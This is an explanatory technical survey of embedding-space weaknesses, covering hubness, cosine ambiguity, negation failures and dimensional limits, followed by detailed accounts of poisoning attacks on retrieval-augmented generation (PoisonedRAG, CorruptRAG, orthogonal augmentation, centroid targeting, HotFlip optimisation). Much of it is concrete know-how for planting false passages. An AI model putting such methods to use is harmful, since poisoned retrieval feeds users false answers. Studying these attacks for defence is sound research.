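Hubs form because a point slightly nearer to the middle of the data is slightly nearer to everything else, and in high dimensions this small advantage decides many comparisons. Hubness seems to depend on how the data is distributed, although *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) describes it as a generic result of high dimension, whatever the distribution. *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces* (2023) reports skewness of −0.10, 2.32 and 11.62 for normally distributed random data in progressively more dimensions, but only 0.05, 0.27 and 0.37 after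 scaling the same kind of data to length 1. Points spread evenly over a sphere have no middle, but real embeddings do because they are anisotropic and clustered, so normalising them doesn't guarantee that hubs disappear.

The severity of this problem varies greatly between models. *HypRAG* (2026) reports a test with 100,000 passages from the MS MARCO collection and 6,980 queries, with ten results per query. In one experimental model that used a single token's vector for the whole text, 97.45% of the passages never appeared in any result. At least 30% had to be left out, because 6,980 queries with ten results each offer only 69,800 places. But the remaining 2,550 passages filled all those places, an average of 27 each. An attacker would want to control a passage that appears this often, though how far a model's geometry predicts its vulnerability is a separate question.

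### Is cosine similarity about similarity?

Vectors with large norms can also become hubs, because ranking by dot product favours them and can put them in many result lists. Cosine similarity removes this advantage, but it has its own weakness when the model was trained using dot products.

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, showed this for matrix factorisation, a linear method that recommender systems use to give users and items vectors. Suppose a user has the vector (3, 1) and two films have the vectors (2, 1) and (2, −1). The predicted ratings are the dot products, 7 and 5. Now halve the first coordinate of every film and double that of every user:

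| Scaling of the films' first coordinate | User | Films | Predictions | Cosine between the films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| × 1 | (3, 1) | (2, 1), (2, −1) | 7, 5 | 0.60 |
| × ½ | (6, 1) | (1, 1), (1, −1) | 7, 5 | 0 |
| × 2 | (1.5, 1) | (4, 1), (4, −1) | 7, 5 | 0.88 |

The predictions are identical in all three rows, so a training objective that depends only on the predictions has the same value for each. Yet the films are unrelated in one row and nearly the same in another. Steck and colleagues worked out an extreme case in which every item has a cosine of 0 with every other item. They also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five known clusters, and the similarities between items changed drastically with the scaling.

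The problem depends on the training objective. If it penalises large user vectors and large item vectors separately, the ambiguity disappears, but nothing guarantees that the resulting cosines are the best. Steck and colleagues expect similar or worse problems in deep networks, but their proofs and experiments cover only linear models.

Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, replies that the problem is training without normalisation. If the loss already uses vectors of length 1, the model can't stretch a coordinate without changing the scores. Scaling the vectors to length 1 afterwards doesn't help, because the arbitrary stretching has already happened. The note has mistakes, including a claim that stretching two vectors in the same way preserves their dot product, which is false in general. Its main point is still sound, and is close to Steck and colleagues' own recommendation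 to train on the cosine.

Most current embedding models are therefore fairly safe from this criticism. DPR is more exposed because it was trained with plain dot products. In principle, one could stretch its passage vectors along one dimension and shrink its question vectors along the same dimension by the same factor without changing any search results. The cosines between passages would change, however, and so would any clusters computed from them.

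### On the topic, but not the answer

Even a well-trained cosine measures only what the training pairs taught. Consider these sentences:

> The museum is open on Sundays.
>
> The museum is not open on Sundays.

A statement and its negation contradict each other, but they share a topic, nearly all their words, and a question that both answer. Training pairs rarely include such opposites, so training does little to move their vectors apart. Pooling makes them even harder to separate because it averages the token vectors. In a 200-token passage, the vector for "not" contributes only 1/200 of the average, so any larger effect has to come from how "not" changes the other tokens' vectors.

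In 2023 Orion Weller and colleagues released NevIR, a test of how well retrieval models handle negation. Each item has two passages that differ mainly in a negation, and two queries, one for each passage. A model gets an item right only if it ranks the passages correctly for both queries, which would happen a quarter of the time by guessing. Most of the models then available did no better than guessing, and embedding models did worse than models that process the query and passage together.

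Swapping the entities in a sentence probably causes similar trouble. "The museum lent the library a painting" and "The library lent the museum a painting" contain the same words. An embedding model can tell them apart because it takes word order into account, but few training examples would have required it to make that distinction.

A search engine arguably should return contradictory statements together, because someone who asks whether a museum is open on Sundays may want to know that sources disagree. Problems arise when people treat a high similarity score as evidence that a passage is correct.

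Closeness also depends on things that have little to do with meaning. In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) used Wikipedia articles to build pairs of documents that differed in one respect, with 250 questions for each test. In the following four tests, both documents contained the answer, so the score should ideally have stayed about the same.

| Property | Scored higher | Scored lower |
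|---|---|---|
| Position | Answer sentence at the start | Same sentence at the end |
| Length | Answer sentence alone | Same sentence followed by the rest of the article |
| Literal match | Name written as in the question | Another form of the same name |
| Repetition | Two extra sentences that mention the name | Two extra sentences that don't |

Fayyaz and colleagues report paired t-statistics, which divide the average difference in score by its standard error. With 250 pairs, anything beyond about ±1.97 is unlikely to be chance. They compared exact matches of a short name with a longer form of the name, and the statistic was 14.4 for the retriever Contriever, in a version trained on search data, and 16.6 for another retriever, Dragon+. The effect is therefore very consistent, but these statistics don't measure how large it is. The statistic for having the answer in the document was often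 weaker than those for the irrelevant properties. The original Contriever, which was trained only to recognise passages from the same document, even scored documents without the answer higher on average.

A further test combined the biases in pairs of documents. One document in each pair repeated the name from the question twice and added a sentence about it that didn't contain the answer. The other contained the answer sentence, with four sentences from an unrelated article before it and the same four after it. The six single-vector retrievers in the main test ranked the document with the answer higher in 0.4% to 2.4% of pairs. ReasonIR-8B, a much larger model, did so in 8.0%.

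Some of this follows from squeezing a text into one vector. If nine sentences had vectors of length 1 at right angles to one another, the average would have a cosine of only 1/3 with each of them. A perfect answer among eight irrelevant sentences would then lose to anything with a cosine above 0.33. The test is deliberately harsh, since an ordinary passage isn't eight-ninths irrelevant, and most of the models in it are several years old. But a short passage that opens with the subject of the question and repeats its name is easy to write, whether or not its contents are true. When Fayyaz and colleagues added a sentence with a wrong answer to the biased document, the retrievers ranked it above the true one every time. (That comparison includes all the other biases as well, so it doesn't show what swapping the answer does by itself.)

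### How many different results can a vector space return?

All these failures concern where a model puts particular texts. In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) asked whether some sets of passages are impossible to retrieve together no matter where the model puts them.

In one dimension, some sets of passages can't be the top results for any query. For example, if three passages are at 1, 2 and 3, a positive query ranks them 3, 2, 1 and a negative query ranks them 1, 2, 3. No query can return the passages at 1 and 3 as its top two (k = 2). More dimensions allow more combinations.

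Weller and colleagues require that for every possible set of k passages out of n, some query vector scores each passage in the set at least 2γ above every passage outside it. The number γ is called the margin. All vectors have length 1. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Take the queries u and w for two different sets. The first set has a passage i that the second lacks, and the second has a passage j that the first lacks.
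2. Query u scores i at least 2γ above j, and w scores j at least 2γ above i. Adding these gives (u − w) · (i − j) ≥ 4γ.
3. Two vectors of length 1 are at most 2 apart, so i − j has length at most 2, and u and w must be at least 2γ apart.
4. Balls of radius γ around all the query vectors therefore don't overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ. Volume in d dimensions grows with the d-th power of the radius, so there is room for at most (1 + 1/γ)^d of them.

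Writing C(n, k) for the number of possible sets, this gives

d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

With γ = 0.1 and a million passages, the bound is 12 dimensions for k = 2, 425 for k = 100 and 3,296 for k = 1,000. Most operators use fewer than 3,296 dimensions.

These are minimums, and Weller and colleagues also tested how many dimensions are needed in practice. They dropped the language model and let an optimiser move the vectors freely, with k = 2, adding passages until it could no longer find a solution. For 100 passages it needed more than 18 dimensions, while the minimum was 4. A curve fitted to small cases and extrapolated very far beyond them suggests that 512 dimensions would stop being enough at about 500,000 passages, and 4,096 at about 250 million.

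The LIMIT dataset tests real embedding models. Each of its 50,000 documents is a short list of things that a made-up person likes, and each of its 1,000 queries asks who likes a certain thing. Two documents answer each query. The answers all come from the same 46 documents, which form 1,035 pairs, so nearly every possible pair answers a query. A person could do the task with a text search. The embedding models found less than 20% of the right documents in their top 100 results, while BM25 was close to perfect.

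When the corpus held only the 46 relevant documents, the best embedding model still had a recall below 60% in its top two results. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given all 46 documents and all the queries at once, answered every query correctly. BM25's success depended on queries and documents sharing words. When Weller and colleagues replaced the items in these documents with synonyms, BM25's score dropped by more than 89%, compared with 38.9% for a Qwen3 embedding model.

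A lack of dimensions does not explain why the models failed on the small version. Weller and colleagues' optimiser could solve it with 12 dimensions, and the models had up to 4,096. Later work further weakens the dimensional explanation.

In *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) cite an older theorem showing that 2k + 1 dimensions are enough for a query to score any given set of k passages above all the others, however large the corpus, if any positive margin will do. For k = 2, that is five dimensions. But with 50,000 passages, the construction guarantees a margin of only about 7 × 10⁻²¹, far below the rounding error of ordinary computer arithmetic.

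They also showed that, for large k, the best margin possible in any number of dimensions is about 1/(2√k), and that a dimension proportional to k · log(n/k) is necessary and sufficient to get close to it. This dimension grows only with the logarithm of the corpus size. At k = 100 the best possible margin is about 0.05, so no number of dimensions would give every set a margin of 0.1. Bangachev and colleagues also found that the sigmoid loss solved the problem in far fewer dimensions than InfoNCE, the loss Weller and colleagues had used for their curve. Some of the apparent limit may therefore come from the training method.

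Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, took passages that real models had already embedded and used the correct answers to search directly for the best vector for each query. On nearly all of 20 datasets, including LIMIT, these vectors could retrieve at least 95% of the relevant passages, while the models' own query vectors rarely retrieved 50%. After further training on LIMIT, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters answered the training queries perfectly but had a recall of 0.068 on new ones, even though every relevant document had appeared in training. A model that keeps a separate vector for each token reached 0.998.

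The 95% is less impressive than it sounds, because many of the datasets have only a few relevant passages per query. When a query has only one relevant passage and all vectors have length 1, using the passage's own vector as the query always gives a perfect score. Still, the experiment shows that the failure comes from how the model turns a query into a vector, not from a lack of room in the embedding space. Wikum and colleagues also construct an artificial task in which a good query encoder exists but a broad class of learning methods would need exponentially many steps to find it. They acknowledge that real search tasks may look nothing like it.

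*Provable Accuracy Collapse in Embedding-Based Representations under Dimensionality Mismatch* (2026) cites experiments in which removing half of a model's dimensions at random reduced its performance by less than 10%, while accuracy fell rapidly once about 90% were gone. The proven limit matters most to someone who wants arbitrary combinations of many passages, such as every novel that meets one of several unrelated conditions. It does not protect against poisoning, because an attacker usually wants one passage to rank high for one question, and a passage at the question's exact position always ranks first under cosine similarity.

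### Relevant passages that rarely surface

When some passages turn up too often in search results, others turn up too rarely. In *With Argus Eyes*, Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which passages an embedding model will miss, before anyone searches for them.

They sampled entities from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and represented each by the opening paragraph of its Wikipedia article. They used each entity's linked entities as queries. A church might be linked to Romanesque architecture, for instance, so a query about Romanesque architecture should retrieve the church. For each query, they ranked the church against 799 entities that had no direct link to the query. Its Retrieval Probability Score is the share of its queries for which it ranked in the top 50.

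Random ranking would give a score of 50/800, or 0.0625. Contriever averaged about 0.11, hardly better than chance, while ReasonIR-8B did considerably better. Entities with low scores tended to lie in particular regions of the space. A small program could predict an entity's score from its vector alone, with a correlation of 0.64 to 0.78 depending on the retriever.

Taghavi and colleagues interpret Contriever's result to mean that it misses nearly 90% of valid retrieval opportunities, which is too pessimistic for ordinary search. Users don't normally search for a church by entering the opening paragraph of an article on Romanesque architecture. The test also used a vector taken from the tokens of the entity's name within the paragraph, whereas a normal index stores one vector for the whole passage.

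Repairing the blind spots gives better evidence that they matter. The Argus program finds names in a document, predicts which will be hard to retrieve, and adds versions of the document with a short background text about those names. Across eight retrievers and three benchmarks, this raised nDCG@10 by 4.5 points on average. With the retriever BGE-M3 on the ImpliRet benchmark, the score rose from 21.1 to 36.2. Adding random encyclopedia text instead raised it only to 21.7, so the gain didn't come from extra text alone. It's less clear how much of the gain comes from predicting the blind spots, because the program wasn't very selective. For BGE-M3, it flagged 77% of the names on ImpliRet and 95% on another benchmark.

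Blind spots also make an attacker's work easier. If the only passage with the correct opening hours lies in a blind spot, questions about opening hours will seldom retrieve it. A false passage then has less competition for a place in the top k, and the language model may never receive the text that contradicts it.

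## How does one inserted passage change the answer to a chosen question?

Getting a false passage retrieved, as in the museum example, doesn't guarantee that the language model will repeat its claim. An attacker who wants a particular false answer to a particular question has to achieve both. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) formulated this goal as an optimisation problem and tested a simple way to approximate the solution.

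### Two conditions from one objective

The attacker picks M target questions, Q₁ to Q_M, and a false answer Rᵢ for each. Write D for the corpus, Γ for the set of inserted passages, and E(Qᵢ; D ∪ Γ) for the k passages that the system retrieves for Qᵢ from the enlarged corpus. The attacker looks for the Γ that maximises

(1/M) · Σ 1[ LLM(Qᵢ, E(Qᵢ; D ∪ Γ)) = Rᵢ ]

Here LLM(Q, E) is the language model's answer to question Q given the passages E, and 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The expression is the answer success rate, the share of target questions that get the attacker's answer.

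An attacker can't solve this directly in a realistic setting. Zou and colleagues assume the attacker can neither read the corpus nor query the system's language model, so the attacker can't compute the expression for a given Γ. They replace the expression with two conditions that each poisoned passage should meet.

The retrieval condition, which comes from the inner term E(Qᵢ; D ∪ Γ), is that the passage must be among the top k for its question, because otherwise the language model never receives it. The generation condition, which comes from the outer term, is that the language model should give the false answer when the poisoned passage is the only one it receives. An attacker can check this second condition with any available language model, without knowing what else the system will retrieve.

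Zou and colleagues call both conditions necessary, but the second, that the passage produces the chosen answer by itself, is a convenient proxy for its effect among other retrieved passages. A passage that meets this condition may still fail when retrieved with three true ones. It might also be possible for a passage that fails by itself to change the answer when combined with others.

If an attacker inserts one passage per question, the attack's success rate is roughly the share of questions for which the system retrieves the passage, multiplied by the share of those for which the model then gives the false answer. If these shares were, hypothetically, 90% and 50%, the attack would succeed for 45% of questions. Perfect retrieval would raise this only to 50%.

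The two conditions can conflict. A copy of the question is about as close to the question as a text can get, but it contains no answer. A persuasive false claim may be worded too differently from the question to rank high. Zou and colleagues therefore build each passage from two parts, written S ⊕ I, where ⊕ joins two texts end to end. Part S brings the passage close to the question, and part I contains the false claim.

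A language model first writes I, a claim of about 30 words that supports the false answer. A model is then given only this text to see whether it produces that answer. If it doesn't, the writing model tries again, up to 50 times. On average, it needed between 1.2 and 2.7 attempts, depending on the dataset.

The making of S depends on the attacker's access. With black-box access, S is simply the question itself. With white-box access, the attacker starts from the question and changes its words, looking for

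S = argmax Sim( f_Q(Q), f_T(S′ ⊕ I) )

over candidate texts S′. Here f_Q and f_T are the encoders for questions and passages, and Sim is the dot product or the cosine. This search took about 26 seconds per passage.

### Five passages among millions

The main experiment used three question-answering datasets, each with its own corpus: Natural Questions with 2,681,468 passages, HotpotQA with 5,233,329 and MS MARCO with 8,841,823. Zou and colleagues drew 100 questions with short factual answers from each dataset. They used GPT-4 to generate a wrong answer to each question and checked by hand that it was wrong. They then inserted five poisoned passages per question. The retriever, Contriever, ranked passages by dot product, and Google's PaLM 2 generated an answer from the top five.

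Without poisoning, this system answered 70% of the Natural Questions sample correctly, 80% of the HotpotQA sample and 83% of the MS MARCO sample. With the black-box version of the attack, it gave the attacker's answer to 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions, respectively. Seven other language models, including GPT-4 and several small open ones, gave the attacker's answer 88% to 98% of the time.

White-box access didn't help much. On Natural Questions, it raised the average share of poisoned passages in the top five from 96% to 100%, but answer success stayed at 97%. On HotpotQA, answer success fell from 99% to 94%. Zou and colleagues suspect that changing the words slightly damages the passage's meaning, and that an intact question at the start may help the language model connect the claim to what the user asked.

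The size of the corpus hardly mattered. In DPR's Wikipedia corpus of 21 million passages, black-box attacks succeeded 94% to 100% of the time. This makes sense because a poisoned passage competes only with the few passages closest to the question, and adding millions of texts on other subjects doesn't change those.

The attack also rarely affected other questions. Of 1,000 questions that the attacker hadn't targeted, only 0.3% retrieved a poisoned passage in the black-box version, and none of their answers changed. An operator who spot-checks a system with ordinary questions would therefore probably not notice the attack.

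The 97% is less impressive than it looks, partly because of how the test was set up. The prompt instructed the language model to answer from the passages it received and to reply that it didn't know if they held no answer, so in giving the false answer it was partly following instructions. The scoring was also lenient, counting a reply as a success if the false answer appeared anywhere in it. When Zou and colleagues read the replies themselves, the figure on Natural Questions hardly changed for PaLM 2 (98%) but fell from 97% to 92% for GPT-4. In one case, the model-written passage set the false claim in an alternate universe, and GPT-4's reply noted this and also gave the correct answer.

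### What happens when one condition is missing

Zou and colleagues also inserted each part alone. Each cell in the table gives the average share of the top five that was poisoned, followed by the answer success rate.

| Inserted text | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 100% / 3% | 100% / 6% | 100% / 2% |
| False claim alone | 48% / 69% | 99% / 100% | 36% / 57% |
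| Question and false claim | 96% / 97% | 100% / 99% | 89% / 91% |

Copies of the question filled the top five results but almost never produced the attacker's answer, because they contained no answer for the language model to repeat. They presumably also kept the model from answering correctly, since they left no room for true passages, but the answer success rate doesn't measure that.

Two attacks borrowed from other work almost always failed on Natural Questions. The first, which its inventors designed to be retrieved for many different queries, used nonsense text optimised only to lie close to the question. This text made up 99% of the top five results but succeeded only 1% of the time. The second used text optimised only to make a language model produce the false answer. It never reached the top five and succeeded 2% of the time.

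The false claim alone did much better than either. On Natural Questions it took up a little under half of the top five results and still produced the attacker's answer for 69% of questions. A short text that makes a claim about a question's subject is already fairly close to the question, because the model has learned to put texts on the same topic together. Adding the question improves the ranking considerably, but many false claims rank high enough without it.

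On HotpotQA, the false claims filled 99% of the top five results without a copy of the question attached, and the attack succeeded 100% of the time. This is probably because a HotpotQA question combines facts from more than one Wikipedia article. A true passage usually covers only one of the question's subjects, while a false claim written for the question can mention them all and so be closer to it in the embedding space than any true passage. For such questions, someone who publishes a false statement in good faith could have the same effect as an attacker, and a filter that looks for copied questions would not detect either one.

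### One false passage among true ones

In the main experiment, the attacker inserted as many passages as the system retrieved. In most cases the language model therefore received almost nothing but false evidence, and even a careful reader with no other source would have repeated it. A test that mixes false and true passages says more about how easily the model is misled. Zou and colleagues ran one by fixing the number of poisoned passages in the top five. These are the answer success rates for the black-box version:

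| Poisoned passages in the top five | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

A single false passage changed the answer about half the time, even though four ordinary passages accompanied it. Those four may have done little to counter it. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o-mini to judge the top five passages that an unpoisoned system retrieved for each of 50 Natural Questions queries. For most queries, fewer than three of the five supported the correct answer, and the rest were merely on the topic. This means that often only one or two passages contradict the false one.

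The 2024 PoisonedRAG attack was tested on language models from 2023 or early 2024. Zhang and colleagues repeated it on somewhat newer models, with one inserted passage per question instead of five. The black-box version succeeded for 52% of Natural Questions queries with GPT-4o, 58% with GPT-4-turbo and 69% with GPT-4o-mini. The lowest of these rates is slightly above the 48% that Zou and colleagues measured when one of the five passages was poisoned. The older GPT-3.5-turbo gave the attacker's answer 54% of the time, so these results don't show that newer models are more resistant.

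The same paper introduces an attack called CorruptRAG, which is designed to use only one passage per question. The paper argues that inserting enough false passages to outnumber the true ones takes a lot of effort and is easy to notice. As in PoisonedRAG, the passage opens with the question. To explain why true passages contradict it, the passage then mentions the correct answer, dismisses it as out of date, and presents the false answer as current. In the museum example, the true passage with Sunday opening hours would then look like an old timetable.

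To write such a passage, the attacker has to know the correct answer, which PoisonedRAG doesn't require. This isn't much of an obstacle, since the attacker can ask the system the question beforehand.

A second version of CorruptRAG has a language model rewrite the text as a more natural statement about the subject. The purpose is to affect related questions too, such as one about which days the museum is closed. The answer success rates on Natural Questions, with one inserted passage per question, were:

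| Attack | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | GPT-4-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 54% | 69% | 52% | 58% |
| CorruptRAG, first version | 90% | 97% | 89% | 94% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten | 94% | 95% | 85% | 93% |

On the other two datasets, both versions of CorruptRAG succeeded between 84% and 98% of the time. The gap comes from the generation condition, since the system retrieved the poisoned passage for 98% or 99% of the Natural Questions queries under all three attacks. When the passage makes only a bare false claim, the model has to choose between two sources that disagree, and it chooses the false one about half the time. CorruptRAG gives the model a reason to discount the other source. That reason is plausible because real corpora do contain outdated pages, and nothing in the passages lets the model check which claim is newer.

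The attack succeeded about as often when the system retrieved 30 passages instead of 5. PoisonedRAG depends more on the share of retrieved passages that are poisoned. When Zou and colleagues retrieved 50 passages for each HotpotQA question, at most five of them poisoned, its success rate in changing the answer fell from 99% to 41%.

The two parts of a passage don't seem to have entirely separate functions. When Zhang and colleagues moved the question to the end of the passage in the first version of CorruptRAG, the system retrieved the passage just as often, but answer success with GPT-4o-mini fell from 97% to 78%. The order made almost no difference for PoisonedRAG with five passages (97% and 96%), perhaps because the model had little true evidence left to use instead.

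GPT-4o resisted all three attacks in the table better than the smaller GPT-4o-mini did, on all three datasets. This may mean that more capable models weigh conflicting passages better, but even GPT-4o gave the false answer to at least 84% of questions under CorruptRAG. Neither paper tested any model released after 2024, so their percentages aren't estimates for current assistants.

### Why a false claim doesn't push the passage away

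Text joined to a question must affect the passage's single vector, so it isn't obvious that the passage should stay close to the question. Xian, Zhang and colleagues (2024) propose an explanation in *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains*, which they call orthogonal augmentation (orthogonal means at right angles).

Let q be a question, p the added text and f the embedding model. If f(q) and f(p) are close to orthogonal, they say, then

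f(q ⊕ p) ≈ f(q) + v, where v · f(q) ≈ 0

In words, the added text shifts the embedding by some vector v, and the shift is at right angles to the question's embedding. The dot product between the question and the longer passage is then

f(q) · f(q ⊕ p) ≈ f(q) · f(q) + f(q) · v ≈ f(q) · f(q)

This is the score that a bare copy of the question would get. Under dot-product ranking, the false claim costs the passage nothing.

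In two dimensions, suppose the question is at (4, 0) and the added text shifts the vector by (0, 2), which puts the passage at (4, 2). The passage's dot product with the question is 16, the same as the question's with itself. The cosine is lower, because the passage vector is longer and points in a slightly different direction. If a perpendicular shift is r times as long as the question's vector, the cosine is 1/√(1 + r²). Here r is 0.5 and the cosine is 0.89. It would be 0.71 if the shift were as long as the question's vector, and 0.45 if it were twice as long.

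Even these lower values can be enough for a poisoned passage to outrank ordinary passages, which aren't very close to the questions they answer. Xian and colleagues measured the angle between medical questions and the five nearest passages to each in a corpus of textbooks. With Contriever the average was about 70 degrees, a cosine of 0.34. A poisoned passage would therefore outrank the average one of these passages as long as its shift was less than about 2.7 times the length of the question's vector. With MedCPT, a retriever trained on medical searches, the angles were 41 to 53 degrees, so a poisoned passage would have to be closer to the question to rank first.

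To check the property itself, they joined medical questions to other texts and measured the direction in which the embedding shifted. The average angle between the shift and the question's embedding was between 92 and 99 degrees. At 99 degrees, a shift half as long as the question's vector leaves a cosine of 0.88, compared with 0.89 at 90 degrees, so the deviation from a right angle hardly matters. The published figures are puzzling, because an angle above 90 degrees implies a negative dot product and the paper lists small positive ones. Whatever their sign, these dot products are less than 5% of the question's dot product with itself.

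Near-right angles are not very surprising, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. There is no particular reason to expect unrelated text to move the vector towards the question or away from it.

### The medical experiments

Xian and colleagues tested how widely this works in practice, using 225 set-ups that combined three medical corpora, three retrievers, five sets of questions and five kinds of added text. The corpora were textbooks, a clinical reference work and about 2 million abstracts from PubMed, the public database of biomedical literature. Each question set had between 500 and 4,183 questions. As in the black-box version of PoisonedRAG, each poisoned passage consisted of a question followed by the attacker's text.

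The added text usually had nothing to do with the question. It included invented personal data, such as a fictional student's email address, and false claims written for general-knowledge questions. For example, a passage could open with a question about heart disease and then describe what people wear on a Dutch national holiday.

The poisoned passage ranked in the top two for 58% to 100% of questions, depending on the set-up, and first for 56% to 100%. The kind of added text mattered less than the retriever and the question set. In a smaller test with legal questions and two retrievers, the range was 78% to 92%.

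These are retrieval success rates, the share of questions for which a poisoned passage is among the top results. Xian and colleagues didn't measure what a language model would answer. A model that receives a passage about holiday clothing for a question about heart disease will probably ignore it, so most of these passages would fail the generation condition. But the experiment shows that the first half of a passage can get it ranked highly almost regardless of what follows, so the attacker can write the second half to influence the language model.

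### Where the property could fail

Xian and colleagues observed orthogonal augmentation in particular models, but no theorem guarantees it. It would fail in a model that gives each token the same vector regardless of context and then averages those vectors. If a 20-token question in such a model is followed by 20 tokens of text whose vector is orthogonal to the question's, the average contains only half of the question's vector, so its dot product with the question falls by half. With 60 tokens of such text, the dot product falls to a quarter of its original value. If the question's vector and the added text's vector have equal magnitude, the cosine is then 0.32, slightly below the 0.34 of an average clean passage with Contriever.

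This affects real models somewhat less because their layers mix information about the question into the vectors of the later tokens. Fayyaz and colleagues also found that models favor the beginning of a document, which would help a passage that opens with the question. But both effects depend on the model, and a long false article that follows a short question may well not be retrieved.

Question length matters for some retrievers, but it can't be the whole explanation. Contriever's retrieval success was only 58% to 64% on the set with the shortest questions, which average 17 tokens, and 99% or 100% on the set with the longest, which average 177. Xian and colleagues suggest that long questions also explain the high rates on PubMedQA, but by their own statistics its questions average only 24 tokens. MedCPT did better on the shortest questions (81% to 99%) than on a set with questions more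 than three times as long (71% to 85%).

MedCPT doesn't fit the stated premise either. Even the least similar texts in the test were far from orthogonal to the questions, with an average dot product of 62.5, compared with 88.8 for a question with itself. Yet the shifts were still close to right angles. The pattern may be more general than Xian and colleagues claim, or it may have a cause they haven't identified.

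The property can't hold exactly for models that scale every embedding to length 1, as most current ones do, because any change of direction lowers the dot product. For these models, the argument applies to the vector before scaling, and the cosine formula gives the final score. DPR uses separate networks for questions and passages, so the passage network may not place a copy of the question where the question network places the original. The attacker's starting point may therefore already be some distance from the question.

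Users also rarely type a question exactly as the attacker expected. Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 rephrase each target question five ways and left the poisoned passages unchanged. In the black-box setting, the share of questions that got the attacker's chosen answer fell from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions, from 99% to 93% on HotpotQA and from 91% to 79% on MS MARCO. Xian and colleagues describe the loss in their rephrasing test as slight, and it was in most of their set-ups, but in the worst one retrieval success fell from 81% to 52%.

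## How can a few passages be retrieved for many different queries?

PoisonedRAG requires the attacker to know the question in advance, and its success rate drops when users word the question differently. An attacker who wants to reach everyone who asks about a town museum can't list every question they might type, but may not need to. An embedding model places questions on the same topic close together, so a passage in the middle of that group can be close to all of them, including questions the attacker never thought of.

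### The best position for one passage

Suppose an attacker has collected m queries with embeddings q₁, …, qₘ, and a poisoned passage has the embedding p. The passage's average similarity to the queries is

(1/m) · (q₁ · p + … + qₘ · p) = c · p, where c = (q₁ + … + qₘ) / m

The vector c is the centroid of the query vectors. A passage's average similarity to the queries equals its similarity to c, so the attacker can replace a hundred thousand queries with a single target vector.

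If p has length 1, then c · p = |c| cos θ, where θ is the angle between the passage and the centroid. This is largest when θ is 0, so the best passage points in the same direction as the centroid. Its average similarity to the queries is |c|, the centroid's length.

If the queries also have length 1, the centroid's length depends on how alike they are. Multiplying out |c|² gives the average of m² dot products. In m of them a query is multiplied by itself, which gives 1. The rest are cosines between different queries. If s is the mean of those cosines, then

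|c|² = 1/m + (1 − 1/m) · s

The table shows this for two sets of 100 queries. For comparison, the middle column gives the average similarity for a passage at the position of a randomly chosen query from the set.

| Mean cosine between different queries | Passage at a random query | Passage in the centroid's direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.31 |

The centroid's direction does better because averaging the queries cancels much of what is peculiar to each and keeps what they share. In the first set, a passage can be fairly close to the queries, and closer to them than they typically are to one another. In the second set, the queries have little in common, so even the best position is far from most of them.

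### A high average may not be enough

To appear in the top k for a query, the poisoned passage has to outscore the k-th best genuine passage, and the average does not account for this threshold.

Suppose two queries are at (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6). Their centroid is (0.8, 0), so the poisoned passage with the highest average score is at (1, 0) and scores 0.8 with both. If the k-th genuine passage for each query scores 0.85, the system retrieves this poisoned passage for neither query. A poisoned passage at (0.8, 0.6) scores 1 with the first query and 0.28 with the second. Its average is lower, at 0.64, but the system retrieves it for the first query.

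The threshold also depends on the model. In Microsoft's E5 models, cosines mostly lie between 0.7 and 1, so even unrelated queries have a centroid longer than 0.8. But genuine passages also get high scores in these models, so a poisoned passage with an average cosine of 0.8 might not outrank any of them.

Ben-Tov and Sharif (2025), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, explain why attackers use the average anyway. The attacker's real goal is to maximise the share of queries for which some poisoned passage beats the threshold, but an attacker who can't read the corpus doesn't know the thresholds. The goal is also hard to optimise directly, because a small improvement in wording usually doesn't change whether a passage beats a threshold. An attacker can compute the average similarity without access to the corpus, and it rises smoothly as the wording improves. In Ben-Tov and Sharif's single-passage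 attacks, the average similarity and the share of queries rose together.

An attacker who can insert several passages can divide the queries into groups and aim one passage at each group. In the example, two passages at the positions of the two queries would both succeed. Attackers usually form the groups with k-means. For n query embeddings of length 1 whose centroid has length |c|, the sum of squared distances to the centroid is n(1 − |c|²). K-means reduces the total of these sums across groups, so it tends to produce groups with long centroids. This suits the attack because one passage can have a high average similarity to a group whose centroid is long.

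K-means doesn't account for the thresholds, so its groups aren't necessarily the best ones for an attacker. Ben-Tov and Sharif argue that finding the best passages is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. (Their published proof has a gap, because it requires vectors of length 1 but uses longer ones, though mathematicians have proved that similar covering problems are NP-hard.) Ben-Tov and Sharif compared several ways of grouping queries, and k-means generally worked best.

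### From a target vector to a text

Computing a centroid is quick, but finding a text whose embedding points in the same direction is much harder. No known formula converts an embedding back into text, and there are too many possible texts to try them all. Su, Nakov and Cardie calculate in *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (2024) that a vocabulary of 32,500 tokens allows about 10¹³⁵ texts of just 30 tokens.

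Most attacks of this kind build on HotFlip, a method that Javid Ebrahimi and colleagues published in 2018 for misleading text classifiers. It starts with any text and improves it by replacing one token at a time, using the gradient to decide which replacements to try. During training, the gradient shows how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. HotFlip keeps the weights fixed and calculates how a small change in a token's starting vector would affect the similarity to the target.

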